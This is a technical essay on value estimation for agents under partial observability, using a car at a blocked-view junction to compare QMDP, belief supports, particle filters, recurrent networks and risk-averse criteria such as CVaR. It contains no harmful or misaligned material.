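QMDP takes the maximum over next actions after the next state s′ is known. In the fast informed bound, the next action can depend on the old state s and the observation z, but not on s′, as if the agent saw the state one step late. Hauskrecht proves that this bound lies between the true value and the QMDP value.

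The delay helps only with uncertainty that arises during the step. At our junction, the hidden state does not change while the car creeps, so knowing the old state is as good as knowing the new one, and the fast informed bound on the value of creeping is also 9.3. Now suppose that if the road is clear when the car starts to creep, there is a 10 per cent chance that another car is coming by the time it finishes. Looking is instantaneous, so its value stays the same.

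| Value at p = 0.1 | Creep, traffic fixed | Creep, traffic can change | Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 9.3 | 8.67 | 8.4 |
| Fast informed bound | 9.3 | −0.6 | 8.4 |
| True value | −1 | −10.9 | 8.4 |

With changing traffic, the fast informed bound steers the car away from creeping, and QMDP does not. Even if the car knew the road was clear before creeping, it would then have to choose between going and reversing at a 10 per cent risk, a position worth −1. The fast informed bound includes this loss but ignores the car's uncertainty about the road before it moved.

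The extra computation is moderate. Each round of updates takes longer by a factor of roughly the number of actions times the number of observations, and the agent can do all the updates in advance. Hauskrecht tested the fast informed bound on a simulated robot with noisy wall sensors in a 20-room maze. The robot moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The method gave tighter values than QMDP and, on average, better control. He warns that no theory guarantees better control on other problems.

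Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, give a small example in which both QMDP and the fast informed bound fail. An agent must guess which of two equally likely states it is in, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. It can also wait, which gives no observation and switches the state with probability 0.2. Guessing is worth 0.5, but with a discount factor of 0.95, QMDP values waiting at 0.95 and the fast informed bound values it at 0.76. Waiting leaves the agent's belief unchanged, so an agent that follows either method waits forever.

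Their remedy is to lengthen the delay to two steps, which lowers the value of waiting to 0.61. This is still too high. A further refinement uses the fact that one belief can be a mixture of other beliefs in many different ways, each of which gives a valid upper bound. It picks a mixture of highly uncertain beliefs, on the reasoning that these should give a lower bound on average, and in the guessing problem it finds the correct value of 0.5. Krale and colleagues compared the methods on 14 problems. Four of them show the range of results:

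| Problem | Best policy found | Fast informed bound | Two-step delay | Two-step delay, uncertain mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Two doors and a tiger | 19.4 | 87.2 | 49.6 | 40.5 |
| 6 × 6 grid, row hidden | 6.42 | 8.31 | 8.15 | 7.25 |
| Hallway2, a robot navigation problem | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

On Hallway2, the three bounds took 5, 52 and 777 seconds to compute, and even the one that took longest was more than twice the value of the best policy found. That policy may not be optimal, so the true gap could be smaller. Krale and colleagues also used the tighter bounds as a starting point for SARSOP, a program that searches for near-optimal policies and proves how close they are to optimal. On one maintenance problem, the search time fell from 616 to 106 seconds. The policies hardly improved, so the tighter bounds mostly gave a better guarantee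 for a policy that SARSOP would have found anyway. None of these experiments measured collisions.

### Learning values for beliefs or histories

Q-learning can also use the usual update with beliefs in place of states. The agent reaches the belief p = 0.1 after creeping, and as it practises going from there, the Q-value of going settles around −1. The target for creeping is the best Q-value at the next belief, so the Q-value of creeping also falls to about −1. QMDP never makes this correction because its training target uses the value of the true next state, where the right choice is obvious.

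The difficulty is that the number of beliefs grows quickly with the number of hidden states. A grid in steps of 1 per cent has 101 beliefs for two hidden states and about 4.3 trillion for ten. A neural network can generalise between beliefs instead of storing each one, but the agent still needs a filter to compute them. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller, in *Reinforcement Learning Using Approximate Belief States*, describe learning on belief states as promising for small problems but limited by the computation the beliefs require, so they use approximate ones.

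An agent that learns from its history needs no filter. A window of two steps lets it distinguish "just arrived" from "crept forward and saw nothing new". If a car was coming on 10 per cent of its training departures, the agent learns the correct value of −1 for going in the second case. Windows still have the drawbacks described in the last section: they depend on the training traffic, and their number grows rapidly. Whether it uses beliefs or histories, the agent must experience the bad outcome of creeping many times before its estimate is reliable, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

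### Planning for changes in belief

An agent with a model can work out the consequences of creeping without trying it. For each action, it computes every belief that could follow, finds the value of the best action at each one, and weights that value by the probability of the observation that leads there. QMDP can supply the values at the last step of this lookahead. One step is enough at the junction, since creeping leads to a single belief, p = 0.1, where the best remaining action is worth −1. Hauskrecht found that this kind of lookahead tended to improve control in his maze, although the robot took longer to react.

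One step of lookahead is not always enough. If the car had to creep forward twice before it could go or reverse, and could not turn back in between, the calculation would stop after the first move and give that move a value of 9.3. A longer search would find the problem, but with four actions and two possible observations, looking ten steps ahead means considering about a billion sequences of actions and observations.

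Because QMDP values are never too low, the agent can use them to narrow its search. At p = 0.1, it can get 8.4 by looking. QMDP values yielding at 4 and going at −1, so the agent can discard both actions. Only creeping, at 9.3, might be better than looking, so the agent has to examine only that branch. When QMDP values are used this way, an overestimate adds computing time but does not send the car into the road.

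Any such search accounts only for the changes in belief that the model predicts. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* addresses sudden changes in a car's belief about whether other drivers are cooperative or aggressive. The method trains one policy to maximise reward and a second, the contingency policy, that is also penalised for driving at similar speeds to the first, which pushes it towards a different way of crossing. Half of the contingency policy's training episodes start from situations the first policy reached, so that it can learn to take over midway. On the road, a planner simulates both policies against the driver behaviours that are still possible under its current belief and picks the policy with fewer collisions.

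In simulations that included some driver behaviours absent from training, the reward-maximising policy crossed successfully in 49.6 per cent of runs and the contingency policy in 95.4 per cent. The contingency policy had a lower average score because it drove more cautiously. Without the special starting situations, its success rate was 88.5 per cent. Adding the planner to that weaker version raised success only to 89.0 per cent but recovered some of the lost score, so most of the gain in safety seems to come from having a cautious policy. Creeping at our junction is dangerous for a related reason. Before creeping, the car can yield for a reward of 4 whatever is behind the lorry, but afterwards no action is safe in both states.

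### When QMDP is good enough

QMDP can choose well even when its values are far too high. In the problem with two doors and a tiger, an agent that could always see the tiger would earn 10 per step, for a total of 200 with a discount factor of 0.95. QMDP therefore values listening at −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189, nearly ten times what the best policy earns. If the agent believes with probability q that a door is safe, QMDP values opening it at 90 + 110q, which exceeds 189 only when q is above 0.9. Starting from even odds, hearing the tiger once behind the other door gives q = 0.85, and hearing it there twice gives 0.97. The QMDP agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, as the optimal agent does.

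QMDP gets this right because listening is the only way to put off the decision. If the agent could also do nothing without penalty, QMDP would value that action at 190, choose it over listening and never open a door. I therefore expect QMDP to be most dangerous where the agent can delay with a smaller penalty than gathering information carries, for example by creeping.

The danger is smaller when the agent receives observations whatever it does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) justifies using QMDP in its intersection system on the grounds that a car gathers information as it moves towards its goal. This argument is reasonable if moving forward opens up the view, but it fails if the lorry still blocks the view when the car has to commit.

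Aircraft are a better fit, since their sensors report on nearby traffic every second whether or not the pilot manoeuvres. ACAS X, designed to succeed the collision-avoidance system TCAS on large airliners, has the same two-part structure as QMDP. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe how a computer first solves a fully observed MDP, with large costs for near collisions and small ones for alerts, and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system represents its uncertainty about the aircraft's positions and velocities as weighted samples, which it uses to look up results in the table. States with more weight have more influence on the choice of advisory, but the table doesn't account for how uncertain the system will be later.

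This division makes a very large problem manageable. The MDP may need up to 10 million states, but a desktop computer can solve it in about 10 minutes, and the table takes up about 300 megabytes. *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs* (Bai, Hsu and colleagues) says that existing discrete-state POMDP algorithms could not handle the many dimensions of the aircraft problem.

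The published safety results come from the system's developers. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, simulated millions of encounters drawn from a model of US airspace based on nine months of radar records. They ran TCAS and ACAS X on identical encounters, with standard models of sensor noise and pilot response. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk ratio was the probability of a near mid-air collision with a collision avoidance system divided by the probability without one.

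| Risk ratio, per cent | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions that the system caused | 1.62 | 0.809 |
| Near collisions that it failed to prevent | 1.90 | 0.67 |
| Total, as published | 3.60 | 1.48 |

The total fell by 59 per cent. ACAS X also gave fewer alerts, by 59 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 50 per cent according to its results section, so it did not improve safety by alerting more often. However, the developers had adjusted its costs over nine rounds of testing, and the simulations compared two whole systems. TCAS uses a single best estimate of each aircraft's state, but it also follows hand-written rules and extrapolates flight paths in straight lines. The simulations therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from weighting by uncertainty, or whether a planner that anticipated future observations would have done even better.

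## How the set of possible states changes value estimates

The agent averages values only over the states it considers possible, which are called the belief support. If the support leaves out the state with a hidden car, the average omits the −100 for that state, however well the agent learned that value. If the support still includes a car that has driven away, the average counts a collision that cannot happen. The agent has to revise the support after every action and observation.

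### Updating the support on a grid

Let B be the current support. After action a and observation z, the new support is

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and Pr(z | s′) > 0 }.

The agent lists every state it could have reached from somewhere in B, then strikes out those that could not have produced z.

The grid below uses the movement rule from Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu. The agent moves one square in the direction it chooses, but with probability 0.1 it slips and moves two. Walls stop it. Square a3 has a lamp that the agent sees only when standing there, and b4 is a pit. The agent starts in a1 or c1 and doesn't know which.

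| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | start? | | lamp | |
| b | | | | pit |
| c | start? | | | |

| Step | Action | Squares it could reach | Observation | New support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | a2, a3, c2, c3 | no lamp | a2, c2, c3 |
| 2 | right | a3, a4, c3, c4 | no lamp | a4, c3, c4 |
| 3 | left | a2, a3, c1, c2, c3 | lamp | a3 |

In the first two steps, the agent sees no lamp, which rules out a3. In the third, it sees a lamp, which rules out every square except a3, so the agent now knows that it started in the top row. If it had seen no lamp at step 3, the support would have grown to four squares: a2, c1, c2 and c3.

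The slip probability of 0.1 does not affect these tables, because the update only requires knowing that a two-square move can happen. After step 2, the agent is in c3 with probability 0.74, c4 with 0.17 and a4 with 0.08. If it slipped only once in a thousand moves, c3 would have probability 0.997 and a4 only 0.001, but the support would be the same three squares.

The set of possible states is enough to determine whether an outcome is certain. At step 2, moving down could take the agent from a4 into the pit, and moving up could take it there from c4, so neither move is safe in every possible state at either slip rate. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) relies on a general form of this result. If some policy avoids all unsafe states with certainty and reaches the goal with probability one from a given belief, then such a policy exists from every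 belief with the same support.

With a risk limit above zero, the probabilities matter again. Moving down at step 2 has a 7.4 per cent chance of ending in the pit at the original slip rate and a 0.1 per cent chance at the lower one. A limit of 1 per cent would therefore allow the move at the lower slip rate but not at the original one, although the support is the same for both.

### One value for two beliefs

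At the junction, the beliefs p = 0.005 and p = 0.5 have the same support, {clear, coming}, but going is worth 9.45 at the first and −45 at the second. A Q-function that receives only the support has to give both beliefs the same value. That value is an average over its training visits, as it was for an agent that saw only the parked lorry.

If p is 0.5 on one visit in 200 and 0.005 on the rest, going has the highest average value, so the agent goes every time. Half of its departures at p = 0.5 end in a collision.

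This loss of detail matters when two beliefs with the same support require different actions. The problem with two doors and a tiger is an extreme case. Listening is 85 per cent reliable, so it never rules out either door, and the support never changes. An agent that sees only the support can't distinguish hearing one growl from hearing ten. Its best policy is to listen forever, for a total of −20 with a discount factor of 0.95, while the best known policy earns 19.4. Adding the latest sound to the agent's input doesn't help, because opening a door after a single growl earns −6.5 on average.

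The set of possible states, called the support, is much more useful when clues are conclusive. Carr, Junges and colleagues describe a task in which the agent sees either orange or blue near the start and must choose the matching action at the end. The two colours lead to separate sets of states, so the support preserves the clue until the agent has to choose. This helps explain why agents in their experiments learned faster with the support as an extra input, although it did not make them safe.

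Richer summaries can hide differences between beliefs too. Suppose a hidden car is equally likely to be 20 or 60 metres away. The mean distance is 40 metres and the standard deviation is 20 metres, but a belief with a single broad peak at 40 metres can have the same mean and standard deviation. A network that receives only these two numbers can't distinguish the beliefs, even though the car cannot be at 40 metres under the first and is most likely to be there under the second. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) compared ways of turning a belief into network input on eight tasks, keeping the filter and the learning method fixed. A summary from which the belief could be accurately reconstructed was not necessarily a good input for control. Training the summary to predict something relevant to the task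 often helped, but could do harm if the summary lost the information about uncertainty that an agent needs to decide when to gather information.

### When a possible state disappears

A particle filter approximates a belief with a set of samples, called particles, each a guess at the full state. After every step, the filter moves each particle according to the transition probabilities and weights it by how well it fits the observation. It then usually draws a new set, favoring particles with higher weights. The method can handle problems far too large for an exact belief, but a state with no particle has an estimated probability of zero.

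If N particles are sampled independently from the correct belief, the chance that none of them represents a state with probability p is (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.005, a filter misses the oncoming car 61 per cent of the time with 100 particles and 0.7 per cent of the time with 1,000.

| Probability of a car | Missed by 100 particles | Missed by 1,000 particles | Particles needed to miss it 1 per cent of the time |
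|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13% | under 0.0001% | 228 |
| 0.005 | 61% | 0.7% | 919 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 4,603 |

Whenever the filter misses the car, going scores 10. With the original rewards, this changes little at p = 0.005, because going was already the best action. But if the designer raises the collision penalty to 10,000 to make the agent more careful, going is worth about −40 and looking is worth 8.97. The agent with 100 particles still goes 61 per cent of the time, because the average then leaves out the state in which the car is coming, and the penalty has no effect. A strict agent does the same, because "coming" is then missing from its support.

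Redrawing the particles can lose a state that the filter had included. If one particle in 100 represents the oncoming car and all weights are equal, the next draw leaves it out with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the engine sensor then sounds an alarm, the correct belief that a car is coming rises from 0.005 to 0.47, where going is worth about −42. But all 100 particles now represent a clear road, so the alarm reduces their weights equally and the filter still gives the car zero probability. Only a transition that lets a new car appear could restore the missing state.

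The effective sample size, a standard check on a particle filter, does not catch this. It estimates how many equally weighted particles the set is worth, and a low value is meant to indicate a problem. For 100 "clear" particles of equal weight, it is 100, the maximum. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) demonstrates the problem with an item hidden in one of 32 boxes. The observation reveals the correct box, but the agent can choose it only if one of its particles is already there. With 64 particles, the calculated probability that none is there is 13.1 per cent, and the rate in 10,000 simulations was 12.8 per cent. When observations had a tiny probability of being misleading, sets of eight particles had an average effective sample size of 81 per cent of the maximum, although 77 per cent of the sets had missed the box. The task has no unsafe states, so it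 measures wrong choices rather than accidents, but the agent at the junction relies on its particles in the same way.

A state can also stay in the support but have almost no weight in the average. If the engine sensor detects nothing three times and the filter treats the readings as independent, p falls from 0.04 to about 0.00007. But the lorry might be muffling the sound, in which case the second and third readings add no information and p should still be 0.005. A strict agent would be unaffected, because "coming" is still on its list of possible states. An agent with a risk limit of 0.1 per cent would drive out when the risk was 0.5 per cent, five times its limit.

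The choice of filter can change an agent's behaviour even when the safety rule stays the same. In simulations described in *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025), a robot had to choose the lowest-cost path with an estimated safety probability of at least 95 per cent. The methods of estimating the belief gave different safety probabilities, so the robot took a different path with each one.

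### When an impossible state stays

The opposite error is to keep a state that the evidence has ruled out. If the agent on the grid ignored the lamp at step 3, its support would contain five squares instead of one. At the junction, a filter might detect a passing car but fail to match it to the one that could have been behind the lorry, so the hypothetical car stays in the support.

Suppose the road is now clear but the filter gives this phantom car a probability of 0.05. The agent estimates that going is worth 4.5 and looking is worth 8.7, so it looks and earns 9 instead of 10. If it can't look and the phantom has a probability of 0.1, it yields and earns 4. If the phantom never leaves the support, a strict agent that can't look may never cross, like the planner that froze at the T-junction with parked trucks.

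A needless yield lowers the agent's reward by 6, while a collision lowers it by 104 compared with yielding. One collision therefore outweighs about 17 needless yields, which is a good reason to keep states on the agent's list too long rather than drop them too soon when stopping is harmless. Stopping isn't always harmless, for example when a phantom appears after the car has crept forward with a van behind it. Neither going nor reversing is then safe in every state on the list, even though going would be fine.

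### Keeping rare states in the filter

The most obvious way to avoid losing a state is to use more particles, but the number needed to keep a state of probability p grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) combines particle beliefs with conformal prediction, which uses a sample of outcomes to calculate a bound that the next outcome will exceed with probability at most δ. This requires at least (1 − δ)/δ samples, so a δ of 0.5 per cent requires at least 199. The bound also assumes that the samples and the next outcome come from the same distribution, so drawing more particles from a wrong belief does not make it valid.

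Particle reinjection adds fresh particles in states that the filter may have lost. If the filter always reserves one of its 100 particles for "coming", an alarm raises the estimated probability of that state from 0.01 to 0.64, which is above the correct 0.47 but far better than zero. Before the alarm, however, 0.01 is twice the correct probability, so the agent looks at quiet junctions when it should go. Giving the reserved particle a weight of 0.005 instead of 0.01 removes this bias, but the designer must know the correct probability. With either weight, the designer must also decide in advance which rare states get a reserved particle.

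Adding a permanent "possibly present" road user applies the same idea to places. The agent assumes that any stretch of road it can't see may contain a car, regardless of the filter's output, and drops the assumption only when it sees that the stretch is empty. A strict agent needs no probability for this. But waiting no longer ensures that all traffic has passed, because another car could always be behind the lorry. The agent therefore waits forever unless it can creep forward to get a better view.

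Designers can also add transitions that may never occur to the model. Carr, Junges and colleagues prove that this preserves guarantees of avoiding unsafe states, provided the model contains every transition that can occur. Extra transitions only make the agent more cautious. Suppose the grid model also lets the agent stay where it is when it tries to move. The support then has five squares after step 1 instead of three, and seven after step 2 instead of three. Seeing the lamp at step 3 still reduces it to one.

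The guarantee does not extend to reaching a goal. Suppose the widened model gives the lorry some chance of driving away at each step, but the lorry has actually broken down. An agent that waits will eventually get a clear view with probability one in the model, but in reality it will stay safe and wait forever. For guarantees that include a goal, Carr, Junges and colleagues require a model with exactly the right set of possible transitions.

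The designer can also widen a probability into a range. If the designer knows only that the engine sensor misses between 12 and 30 per cent of approaching cars, p after a silent reading is between 0.005 and 0.0124. An agent that plans for the upper figure looks before going, which avoids the earlier mistake caused by misjudging the sensor. If the sensor in fact misses 12 per cent, looking first lowers the expected return by 0.48 per crossing. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) develops this approach into a safety guarantee for agents with uncertain perception. The guarantee holds only if the true perception model lies within the assumed range, and it weakens as the number of steps grows. If each step is safe with probability at least 0.99, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe for 100 steps is 37 per cent.

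### Do recurrent Q-networks learn beliefs?

Many deep Q-learning agents use a recurrent network instead of an explicit filter. Training might push the network towards computing a belief, since a belief contains everything an agent needs from its past.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested this with five types of recurrent Q-network in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. In one task, the agent sees at the start which way the treasure is, then has to remember it while walking down a corridor of 50 or 100 squares. In another, it climbs a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude. They computed the correct belief separately, exactly for the corridor and approximately, with a particle filter, for the mountain. During training, they estimated the mutual information between this belief and the network's internal state (the "hidden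 state" of the title). Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Mutual information and reward generally rose together. In the 50-square corridor, their correlation was 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The best networks reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits. In the other tasks, the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.60. Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables irrelevant to the reward. As training progressed, the networks' internal states held less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones.

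This is good evidence that Q-learning can produce something like a belief without being explicitly trained to, but weaker evidence that the network will retain information about a rare danger. Suppose p is 0.5 on one visit to the junction in 100 and 0.005 otherwise. Knowing which value applies provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, less than the gap between the best corridor networks and a perfect score. A network could therefore score well on mutual information and still fail to distinguish visits where going is safe from those where it leads to a collision half the time. Lambrechts and colleagues also found that the networks held less information about the belief when more of the actions were random, so the internal state may be least reliable in unusual situations.

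A network can also act well without strictly computing a belief. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents on several tasks, including versions of the tiger problem. These agents learned policies directly instead of Q-values. Kuo and colleagues tried to translate the network's internal state into the correct belief, and the belief back into the internal state. In a simple gambling task, translating the state into the belief worked well even for an untrained network, because its state held a detailed record of the past from which a powerful decoder could compute the belief. Successful decoding alone is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned. The results from Lambrechts and colleagues are more convincing because the information about relevant and irrelevant variables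 changed in opposite directions during training.

After training, the second translation still worked poorly for the recurrent layers, even in agents that earned close to the best possible reward. Agents that also learned to predict their next observation and reward had a layer that matched the belief much more closely. They also did better when conditions changed. Kuo and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on a tiger problem where the tiger moves, with 70 per cent reliable listening, and tested them at 80 per cent. The agents that learned to predict scored −15.9 on average, and the others scored −25.6.

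*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that the internal state represents only the part of the belief on which the best action depends. This fits the fading of irrelevant variables. It is worrying for safety because training determines what counts as relevant. If no car ever came from behind a lorry in training, remembering the lorry would not have affected the reward, so training would not have taught the network to do so.

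A very simple network would be enough at our junction, because each sensor reading adds a fixed amount to the log odds that a car is coming. At p = 0.04 the log odds are −3.18, and a silent reading adds −2.12, for a total of −5.30, or p = 0.005. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear recurrent filter can reproduce beliefs exactly in this way when transitions are deterministic, as they are while the car waits. The filter in the proof is constructed by hand, which shows that suitable weights exist. Whether Q-learning finds them depends on how often training includes the crossings where they matter.

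## Risk-averse and worst-case Q-values

When an agent averages over its belief, 199 clear crossings can outweigh one collision, even if the filter gives every possible state the right probability. Without changing the rewards, a designer can make the agent more careful by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability. The possible weightings range from the ordinary average to a rule that counts only the worst outcome.

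### Averaging only the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.05, the agent ranks the possible returns of an action from worst to best and averages those in the lowest 5 per cent of the probability distribution. With α = 1, CVaR is the expected return, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the minimum return.

At p = 0.005, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes for going consists of the 0.5 per cent in which a car is coming and another 4.5 per cent in which the road is clear. The same split applies to looking:

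- go: (0.005 × (−100) + 0.045 × 10) / 0.05 = −1
- look: (0.005 × 3 + 0.045 × 9) / 0.05 = 8.4

Yielding pays 4 in both states, so its CVaR is also 4. The agent now looks, although going has the higher expected value.

Dividing by α has the same effect as raising the probability of a car from p to p/α. When p ≤ α, going scores 10 − 110p/α and looking scores 9 − 6p/α. Going therefore scores higher only when α exceeds 104p, which is 0.52 at p = 0.005.

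| α, at p = 0.005 | Go | Yield | Look | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.45 | 4 | 8.97 | go |
| 0.5 | 8.90 | 4 | 8.94 | look |
| 0.05 | −1 | 4 | 8.40 | look |
| 0.01 | −45 | 4 | 6.00 | look |
| 0.005 or less | −100 | 4 | 3 | yield |

An agent that maximizes CVaR also risks a collision if the probability is low enough. With α = 0.05, it goes whenever p is below 0.05/104, or one in 2,080. In the choice between going and looking, this is equivalent to raising the collision penalty from 100 to 2,076.

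The two methods differ when the agent chooses between looking and yielding. CVaR gives extra weight to every bad outcome, including the harmless one in which the agent looks, sees a car and gets 3 instead of 9. At p = 0.045 and α = 0.05, looking has a CVaR of 3.6, so the agent yields. An agent with the higher collision penalty would look, because looking has an expected reward of 8.73.

In return, CVaR protects against a belief that understates the danger. When the filter misjudged the engine sensor, it computed p = 0.005, but the correct value was 0.0124, about 2.5 times as high. With α = 0.4, CVaR multiplies p by 2.5, and the agent correctly chooses to look. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) mentions a general equivalence of this kind between risk-sensitive and robust decisions. But like a harsher collision penalty,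 the multiplier has no effect on a state that the filter has dropped.

Exponential utility is an alternative to CVaR that scores a random return X as (1/β) log E[exp(βX)]. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) explain in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* that for β close to zero this score is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalises spread. At p = 0.005, going scores 9.00 with β = −0.01 and −5.94 with β = −0.05, while looking stays at about 8.97. The agent again accepts a small enough risk. With β = −0.05, it goes when p is below about 0.0002.

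### Scoring each action by its worst state

The worst-case rule drops probabilities altogether. It scores each action by its lowest Q-value over the belief support B, and the agent takes the action with the highest score:

max_a min_{s in B} Q(s, a).

At the junction, the worst-case Q-values are −100 for going, 4 for yielding and 3 for looking. So the agent yields whether the chance of a car is one in two or one in a billion.

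This is more caution than safety requires. Looking leads to no collision in either state, so an agent that only had to avoid collisions could look and earn 8.97 at p = 0.005. The worst-case agent yields and earns 4. Looking improves the return only when the road is clear, but the minimum comes from the other state, where the agent would yield anyway and looking lowers the return by 1. Even without that penalty, looking would only tie with yielding.

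A different criterion, minimax regret, does assign value to the information. An action's regret in a state is how far it falls short of the best action in that state, and the criterion selects the action whose maximum regret is smallest.

| Action | Shortfall if clear | Shortfall if coming | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 104 | 104 |
| Yield | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Look | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent looks, again without needing to know p. But minimax regret doesn't rule out collisions, because the agent would go if every alternative lost more than 104 on a clear road.

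The worst-case rule can also be too optimistic if its Q-values assume that the agent will soon see everything. Creeping forward behind the lorry has fully observed values of 10 and 3, so its worst-case score is 3, even though both going and reversing afterwards can end in −100. The agent still yields, because yielding scores 4. If yielding scored only 2, looking would score 1, and the agent would creep forward and risk the −100. The worst-case score is a guarantee only if the Q-values account for what the agent will still be unable to see later.

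Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the expected value can be a treacherous criterion and introduced Q̂-learning, a counterpart of Q-learning that minimises the worst-case total cost. Written for rewards, a worst-case update keeps the lower of the old entry and the new target:

Q(s, a) ← min { Q(s, a), r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) }.

The entries start high and can only fall. If the agent sees only the parked lorry, its entry for going stays at 10 until the first collision, then drops to −100. The frequency of collisions in training no longer matters, because safe crossings cannot offset a collision, however many there are. But the agent has to experience a collision first, and at p = 0.005 there is a 61 per cent chance that 100 departures pass without one. After a collision, the agent will never go again at any junction that looks the same.

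*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive. One way to soften it is to apply it to only part of the problem. Lin and colleagues use a regular controller that minimises the average running cost and an emergency controller that keeps the system in safe states. They choose the emergency actions to protect against the worst actions the regular controller could take, so that the system stays safe whatever the regular controller does. Their Q-learning method learns the emergency values faster than the regular ones. It assumes that the agent observes its state, so it would not work at the junction without a way to handle the hidden car.

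### Learning the spread of returns

An agent needs the distribution of returns to compute CVaR, but an ordinary Q-value is only the mean of that distribution. Distributional Q-learning learns the full distribution, written Z(s, a), from experience. The target for Z(s, a) is r + γZ(s′, a′), where a′ is usually the action with the highest mean return in s′. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards this target.

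Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, describe three ways to represent Z:

- C51 stores a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced returns.
- QR-DQN estimates a fixed set of quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the return that the agent falls below a fraction τ of the time.
- Implicit quantile networks (IQN) take any level τ as an input and output the return at that level. To estimate CVaR, the agent averages the outputs for random levels between 0 and α.

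These representations can miss rare collisions. Suppose a network estimates 20 evenly spaced quantiles of the return from going, at levels 0.025, 0.075 and so on. At p = 0.005, all 20 are 10, because collisions occupy only the levels below 0.005. The network's CVaR at α = 0.05 is then 10, when the correct value is −1. It would need more than 100 quantiles to register the collision. An IQN agent that draws eight levels between 0 and 0.05 misses the collision 43 per cent of the time, even if the network has learned every quantile perfectly. With 32 draws, this falls to 3 per cent.

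A normal distribution would be simpler but fits the returns at the junction badly. The return from going has a mean of 9.45 and a standard deviation of 7.76. A normal distribution with those values gives a CVaR of −6.6 at α = 0.05, which is too low, and −11 at α = 0.01, where the correct value is −45. Kamran and colleagues reject the normal distribution because they expect the distribution of returns to have several peaks.

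An IQN agent learned to cross and merge at simulated junctions with blocked views. The network received the last five observations, including a "ghost" vehicle at the edge of what the car could see in each lane. Every 0.3 seconds the agent chose to raise, lower or keep its acceleration. It earned 1 for reaching the other side and −1 whenever a separate safety layer overrode it. Each training episode used a new random α, so that a single network could drive at any level of caution afterwards.

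The table compares IQN with a deep Q-network trained on the same rewards and with a rule that always took the fastest action the safety layer allowed. It gives the average crossing time in seconds and the interference, which measures how sharply the safety layer had to intervene. It shows IQN at the α that gave the fastest crossings and at the α that gave the least interference.

| Policy | Exact sensors | Noisy sensors | Noisy sensors, more drivers yield |
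|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, fastest α | 9.8 s / 25.0 | 8.8 s / 43.1 | 9.9 s / 33.3 |
| IQN, most comfortable α | 11.7 s / 10.0 | 11.1 s / 25.5 | 12.2 s / 18.8 |
| Deep Q-network | 20.0 s / 10.8 | 21.4 s / 14.2 | 21.3 s / 20.1 |
| Fastest allowed action | 7.7 s / 83.6 | 7.8 s / 92.3 | 7.7 s / 103.1 |

At its most comfortable setting, the IQN agent needed 72 to 88 per cent less interference than the rule and took about four seconds longer to cross. Lowering α made the agent slower and smoother, as expected.

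The safety layer prevented collisions for every policy, so the results measure only speed and comfort and do not show that CVaR prevents collisions. Kamran and colleagues also used the test scenarios to pick the best of ten values of α separately for each measure, which biases the results in IQN's favor.

The comparison with the deep Q-network is also puzzling. A deep Q-network maximises the mean, which corresponds to α = 1, the least cautious IQN setting, so it should have driven at least as boldly as the IQN agent. Instead, it took more than twice as long to cross as the IQN agent did at its fastest setting. The IQN agent's speed advantage probably comes more from differences in how well the two networks learned the task than from CVaR.

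### Random outcomes and missing data

A return distribution describes how much outcomes vary, but not how much the agent has yet to learn. Suppose the agent has chosen to go 100 times at a new junction and has never met a car. Its estimated distribution puts all the probability on a return of 10, so CVaR is 10 at every α, and the agent chooses to go even at the most cautious setting. Its estimate and its choice would be the same if it had gone only ten times.

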